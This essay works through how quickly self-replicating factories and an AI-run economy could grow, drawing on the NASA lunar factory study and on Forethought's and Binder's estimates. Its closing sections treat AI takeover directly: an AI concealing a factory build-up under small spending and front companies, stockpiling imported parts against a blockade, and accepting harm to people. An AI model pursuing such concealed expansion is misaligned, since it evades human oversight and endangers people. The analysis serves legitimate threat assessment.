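In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group tried to design a factory that would make its own parts. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a 100-ton "seed" that lands on the Moon and unpacks itself. (Robert Freitas later tried to build with diamond.) Some robots melt soil into paving slabs for the factory floor. Others dig up soil for a chemical plant, which extracts the useful elements. Workshops turn these into parts, and assembly robots turn the parts into machines. A roof of solar cells supplies about 1.7 megawatts.

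Unpacking takes a year. The factory is then 120 metres across and can make 100 tons of machinery a year, enough for one copy of itself. If each factory builds its own copy, there are 512 after ten years. If they work together instead, two factories can build a third in six months and three can build a fourth in four months, which gives about 4,550 after ten years. The study's figure is 12,367, but its formula allows only half a year for the first copy. These are working years, each lasting two calendar years, presumably because solar-powered machines would stand idle through the two-week lunar night.

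The group assumed the seed's mass and copying time rather than deriving them. According to Freitas and Merkle, it chose 100 tons partly because NASA could plausibly land that much and partly because earlier studies had used similar figures. It chose one year for much the same reasons. The Space Studies Institute's *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) describes a different design, a 37-ton installation that could copy its main equipment in 90 days.

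### The last few per cent

Closure is the share of a self-copying system's parts, materials and energy that the system can produce itself. A factory with full closure can make enough of every part it contains, fast enough to keep up with its growth.

Earlier studies of space manufacturing had reached 90 to 96 per cent closure on paper. One such design, on the National Space Society's website, produces about 100,000 tons a year and needs 4,400 tons of supplies from Earth. These are materials the Moon lacks and components too difficult to make in space. Engineers call such imports "vitamin parts", by analogy with the substances people need in small amounts but can't make in their bodies. The usual examples are microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

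The NASA group aimed for full closure, meaning that the factory would supply all its own materials, parts and energy, and its design included a seven-ton chip plant. The group argued only that full closure was plausible. Proving it would have required a list of every screw and spring in the factory. Chips have also become much harder to make since 1980, and a single lithography machine for today's most advanced chips weighs more than NASA's entire seed factory.

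The study calculated how much raw material full closure would require. The table shows how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of new machinery.

| Materials in the factory | Elements needed | Soil per kilogram, full closure |
|---|---|---|
| Everything US industry uses | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| A simpler average of US consumption | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| NASA's simplified design | 18 | 45 kg |

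In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil would be enough for 90 per cent closure. Full closure would require digging ten to a thousand times as much, because some elements are very rare on the Moon. Freitas and Gilbreath conclude that it may be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95 per cent and import the rest.

Parts have a similar problem. If the factory can't make its own ball bearings, the designers add a machine that makes them, but that machine has parts too, and some of those may need further machines. If each addition requires r more on average, closing one gap takes

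1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

additions in total. That is 2 if r is 0.5 and 10 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends. The industry of a whole planet shows that the list does end somewhere, but according to the NASA study nobody knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

Imported parts can limit how fast the whole system grows. Suppose each 100-ton factory needs 4 tons of vitamin parts and the outside world supplies 40 tons a year. That supply is enough for the first few doublings. After that, the system can add only ten factories a year, however many it already has, so its growth is no longer exponential even though it makes 96 per cent of its own mass.

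George Friedman, an engineer and research director of the Space Studies Institute, explained why chips top everyone's list of vitamin parts. As Freitas and Merkle quote him, it takes many tons of equipment to make a few ounces of microchips, so a young colony would do better to import them. In a passage that appears in Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech, Part 3*, he complained that people had often assured him self-replication was easy because von Neumann had already supplied the blueprint.

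A later plan, *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017), starts with low closure. It would land about 12 tons of equipment on the Moon over some 20 years and gradually make more of the parts there. An AI on Earth could do the same much more easily, because it could buy its vitamin parts as long as someone was willing to sell them.

### Two estimates of about a year

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought expect an industrial explosion to have three stages. In the first, AIs direct human workers, which brings a one-off gain of perhaps tenfold. In the second, robots replace the workers. The factories would together make everything in them, though no single robot would copy itself. Nanotechnology comes third, after ordinary machines have reached their speed limit, because smaller machines can build things more quickly. In the mail-order scenario, by contrast, the AI starts with nanotechnology.

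Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how fast the number of robots would double at the start of the second stage. Both assume today's machinery and plenty of cheap AI to run it.

One estimate compares the value factories add each year with what the factories are worth. If a $1 billion factory adds $1 billion of value a year, it pays for another factory in one year. For American manufacturing in 2022, Forethought gives $2.6 billion of value added from $5.4 billion of physical capital, or about two years. Both figures must be in trillions, which leaves the ratio unchanged. FRED's *Real Value Added by Industry* (2026), which reproduces official statistics, puts the value added at $2,281 billion in 2017 prices. Opportimes (2026) quotes $2,650 billion from the Commerce Department, which matches Forethought's digits. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023* lists $579 billion of capital for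 hotels and other accommodation alone, so all of manufacturing can't have had only $5.4 billion.

Forethought then guesses that AI management would make the factories two to four times as productive, which would cut the two years to one year or less. The estimate leaves out the mines, railways and power stations that serve the factories and would have to grow with them.

The other method asks how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its own cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night does three times as much, and Forethought doubles this again because AI would direct the robot as well as the best workers. Its work is then worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, the robot pays for itself in

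100,000 / 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years

or five months.

Forethought thinks this is too fast, for two reasons. The $100,000 includes only a small share of the cost of the factory, which the maker spreads over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots doubled every year, each year's robots would have to pay for a whole new set of factories. We can put this into the sum. If a fraction f of the price goes on factories, the doubling time T in years satisfies

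240 × T = 100 × (1 − f + 10f/T)

with money in thousands of dollars. If f is a fifth, T is about 13 months. If the whole price went on factories, it would be about two years. Rushing also costs extra. A new factory now takes one to two years to build, and a five-month doubling would require building one in weeks.

These corrections bring the estimate to between one and two years. But about half of the robot's price may pay for human thinking, such as engineering and management, which AI would make very cheap. That would halve the estimate to about a year or less. Forethought is right to trust this method less than the first, because a robot's work is worth $240,000 only while human wages set the price of labour, and that price would collapse long before robots had replaced everyone.

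Production of smartphones, solar panels and electric cars has doubled about every two years when demand was high, so there is some precedent for a robot industry that doubles every year or two. But those industries could draw on the rest of the economy for parts and workers, and a robot industry that kept doubling would soon be too big to do that.

### How far growth could accelerate

Manufacturers usually get better at making things as they make more of them. Across the economy as a whole, costs have halved roughly every three times that output has doubled. If robots follow that pattern, each halving of their cost will double their growth rate. Suppose the first three doublings take a year each. The next three take six months each, the three after that take three months each, and the total is

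3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 years

The total time never exceeds six years, however many doublings we add. With Forethought's full range of one to five doublings per halving of cost, the total is between two and ten years. The number of robots can't become infinite, so something has to stop the acceleration before then.

Forethought uses biology to estimate a limit on how fast robots could multiply. Some bacteria double within hours, but they may be too simple to build an economy. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double their population in days, and rats can do so in about six weeks. Forethought concludes that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

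Epoch AI accepts comparisons with animals as proof that physical things can double very fast, but considers them weak evidence about AI. One reason for caution is closure, meaning how much of what a system needs it can make for itself. Flies and rats grow by eating food that other organisms have made, and neither can make an electric motor. But evolution did not select for factories that double quickly, so an engineer might do better.

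Sunlight sets a firmer limit. Forethought calculates that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run 10^14 humanoid robots, if each used as much power as a human body. That is about 10^16 watts, or some 500 times what the world uses now, and energy use would reach it after only nine doublings. Nuclear power would add heat to the planet, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. By a simple calculation that ignores feedbacks, an extra 10^16 watts would warm the planet by roughly 5 °C, which an AI that didn't care about people might accept.

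### The growth rate of a machine economy

Damon Binder replaced the analogies with data on what industries buy from one another. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this approach, called input-output analysis, in the 1930s. Its tables show, for example, the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Other tables show the buildings and equipment each industry owns. Binder calculates from the 2017 tables for 402 American industries that a fully automated economy could double its output about every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction delays.

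An economy with a single product shows how the calculation works. Say the product is a general-purpose machine that can make more machines. Let a be the share of yearly output that production itself uses up, including the replacement of worn-out machines. Let b be the stock of machines needed for each unit of yearly output. If the economy makes x machines a year, it has bx machines and gains (1 − a)x new ones. Its yearly growth rate is therefore

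g = (1 − a)x / bx = (1 − a)/b

and its doubling time is ln 2 / g. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.7, g is about 0.71 a year and the doubling time is about 0.97 years.

The logarithm appears because new machines start producing immediately. Forethought's simple division leaves out this compounding, which would shorten its two-year estimate for American factories to about 17 months.

Today's economy grows far more slowly because it runs out of workers to staff new factories. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If robots supplied the labour, reinvesting would make sense for much longer. An economy that reinvested only half of its available output would grow half as fast as one that reinvested all of it, and Binder estimates that it would double in 20 months.

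### From one product to 400

Real industries depend on one another, so no industry can keep growing faster than its suppliers. Suppose an economy makes only machines and energy. Producing one machine a year takes half a machine as equipment and a quarter of a unit of energy. Producing one unit of energy a year takes two machines. Producing one machine a year therefore takes half a machine in the factory and another half in the power station, so the economy grows at a continuous rate of 1 a year and doubles about every eight months. If energy were free, only the half machine in the factory would be needed, and the economy would double about every four months.

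Von Neumann, who had imagined the machine in a sea of parts, also worked out the general case. The numbers a and b become tables, A and B, with a row and a column for every industry, and x becomes a list of what each industry makes. The economy grows fastest when all industries grow together at a single rate g, so that

x = Ax + gBx

On the right, Ax is what the industries use up and gBx is what they add to their equipment. A computer solves the equation for the mix of industries and its growth rate. The fastest-growing mix has much more machinery, metal and construction than today's economy, and far fewer shops and services.

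*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, the first post in Binder's technical series, explains the method in full. He narrows the tables to 398 industries, then adds one for robots and one for computing. The table gives some of his results, with the growth rates converted to months.

| Assumptions | Growth rate a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Machines replace workers; factories keep today's hours | 0.56 | 15 months |
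| Factories run at emergency capacity | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Emergency capacity, with building delays and costlier mining | 0.59 | 14 months |
| The same, with every plant running 168 hours a week | 0.95 | 9 months |
| Emergency capacity with delays, and people consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

The price of robots makes little difference. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as he assumes, the economy still doubles in just over two years at today's working hours. Data for other rich countries give similar results.

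Delays matter more, especially when growth is fast. If a new machine takes L years to come into use, the one-product formula becomes

g = ((1 − a)/b) × e^(−gL)

With the same a and b as before, a six-month delay lengthens the doubling time from 12 months to about 15, and a two-year delay lengthens it to about 24. An AI that made every machine twice as productive would halve the doubling time if there were no delay. With a two-year delay, it would cut the doubling time only from 24 months to 16, so it would also have to find ways to build faster.

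### Starting from today's economy

All these figures describe an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries. Compared with that mix, today's economy has too many restaurants and too few machine tools. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, Binder calculates the fastest way to move from today's mix to that one, assuming that people keep their present standard of living.

Output of machinery and metals would double within months, because the economy makes so little of them now. Electricity would take much longer, because it is already a large industry and power stations need a lot of equipment. With factories working around the clock, electricity output would double in 2.4 years if new plants could start immediately, or in about four years with realistic construction delays. The second doubling would take about two more years. The economy's total output would also take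 several years to double for the first time.

Converting existing buildings and equipment would save a few months at most. Most of this capital is already in use, and much of it is housing, which can't be used to make steel. The number of robots would pass 20 million around the fourth year and reach the hundreds of millions by the eighth.

These first years matter more for a takeover than the eventual growth rate. They begin only when AI can do all the work, and the model assumes that everyone who controls money and land wants the fastest possible build-out.

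### Whether everything can be automated

Economists usually expect far less growth from AI. Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, estimated that AI would add about 1 per cent to American GDP over ten years. Binder replies that Acemoglu essentially assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities. They therefore disagree about what AI will be able to do, and Binder's tables can't resolve that because he assumes full automation in them.

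Models in which automation is gradual pose a more direct challenge. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti estimated how much automation has contributed to American growth over the past 70 years and used the results to calibrate a model of its future. In such models, tasks that machines can't do may hold everything else back, much like the slow steps in Amdahl's law. For example, a car without brakes is worth very little, even if robots make the rest of it cheaply.

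Binder answers that people would move to whatever tasks remained. If robots did 19 tasks out of 20, all the workers could do the twentieth, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. He thinks AI would probably have mastered that task too by then.

This works if most people can learn the twentieth task, such as crawling under a building to connect a cable, but works badly if the task is adjusting a machine in a chip factory, which a former accountant can't learn in a month. It also means that an AI could remain dependent on people for more than four doublings while the economy grows explosively.

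One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* also worried about chips, and thought that doubling the output of advanced ones every year might be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips make up only a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so the economy could make up for long lead times by building a bigger chip industry. The commenter wasn't convinced that money could speed up such a complicated industry. Another reader suggested that older chips would be much easier to make in larger numbers than those that need extreme-ultraviolet lithography.

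Binder admitted that he hadn't looked at chips in detail and that one of his broad industry categories might hide a bottleneck. This is probably the weakest point of the calculation. The United States buys its most advanced lithography machines from the Netherlands, but the model leaves out trade and assumes that American industry could make everything by its own average methods. These machines are like the "vitamin" parts that a self-copying machine can't make for itself, but they look like a minor expense in a table that measures inputs in dollars.

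### Methods, resources and permits

The estimate is too slow because it assumes that methods stay the same. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* drops that assumption and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. Robots don't need offices or driver's cabs, and they could use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since building a machine to last 30 years is wasteful in an economy that doubles every year. Some of the gain comes from old technology. A steel mill in 1947 employed more workers than a modern one but needed less machinery per ton of steel, which is worthwhile when labour costs almost nothing.

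An engineer commented that smaller machines would copy themselves even faster. He had calculated that a self-copying machine shop built at a fifth of normal size could double in about five weeks, because most processes run faster at small scale. He noted that ovens and electric motors are exceptions.

Metals are unlikely to stop the growth. Mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even large increases in its costs do little harm. Copper is one of the harder cases, because an economy ten times as large would have to mine ore with about 0.15 per cent copper, against 0.5 per cent today, and would need more than three times as much equipment per ton of copper. Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring. Oil is scarcer, and building an economy four times as large would use most of what remains.

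Energy is a tighter limit. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, today's solar power equipment takes about 1.6 years to earn back everything that goes into it, so an economy that runs on it can't grow faster than about 0.6 a year (1/1.6). With all the other industries included, such an economy would double in about 17 months, compared with 7 months for one that burns fossil fuels.

Binder then designs a solar power system with panels that last one year instead of 25. In theory, it could double in about two weeks, including its factories and power lines. Epoch AI singled out this study as the only public example of its kind. The design needs solar cells that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and it allows for decades of engineering. Binder suspects that robots and chips might then become the limit because their supply chains are longer.

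Permits and slow adoption could delay all this. Binder calls a few years of slow adoption a "rounding error" because nobody knows whether AI that can do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That comparison is fair for forecasting when the explosion will happen but wrong for assessing a takeover, because a few extra years after such AI arrives could give people time to find out its goals. On permits, he argues that factories would move to whichever state or country allowed them, and that the others would then feel pressure to follow. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview with him, also covers this point.

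### Building in secret or against opposition

Everything so far assumes that people want the factories, but an AI that had to hide its factories would start much smaller. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* uses a simple model in which a separate robot industry receives a fixed share of American GDP each year and reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if that share is 13 per cent, and in about twelve years if it is 0.1 per cent, or roughly $30 billion a year.

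The delay grows slowly as outside funding falls, because the industry does most of its own investing. Each tenfold cut adds ln 10 / g years, or about four years if g is 0.6. An AI that could spend only $300 million a year without attracting attention would therefore need about 20 years to match the American economy, or about 12 to reach a hundredth of its size.

Even these times are optimistic, because the model lets a small industry buy whatever it can't make. A hidden industry would have lower closure than a national one and would have to keep ordering chips, bearings and machine tools, leaving a trail of invoices and deliveries. It would also become harder to hide as it grew. If NASA's lunar factory grew a thousandfold, it would use 1.7 gigawatts and, at the same density, cover a circle nearly 4 kilometres across. An AI could split the work among ordinary-looking companies, but it would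 then need people to run them.

Open opposition could stop the growth. If the machines double every year and an enemy destroys half of them every year, their number stays the same. A blockade could also work, because a factory with 96 per cent closure can't finish a copy without the other 4 per cent. The AI could prepare by stockpiling vitamin parts. In the earlier example, about 4,000 tons of them would be enough for ten doublings, and the chips would take up very little room.

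An AI with a government on its side would have none of these problems at first. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states would have an advantage in an industrial explosion, and whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. A country with a quarter of the world's output would have to triple its output to match all other countries combined, which takes about 1.6 doublings. If the first doubling took four years and the second took two, it would catch up in a little over five years, provided that the other countries didn't grow and kept selling it the parts it couldn't make.
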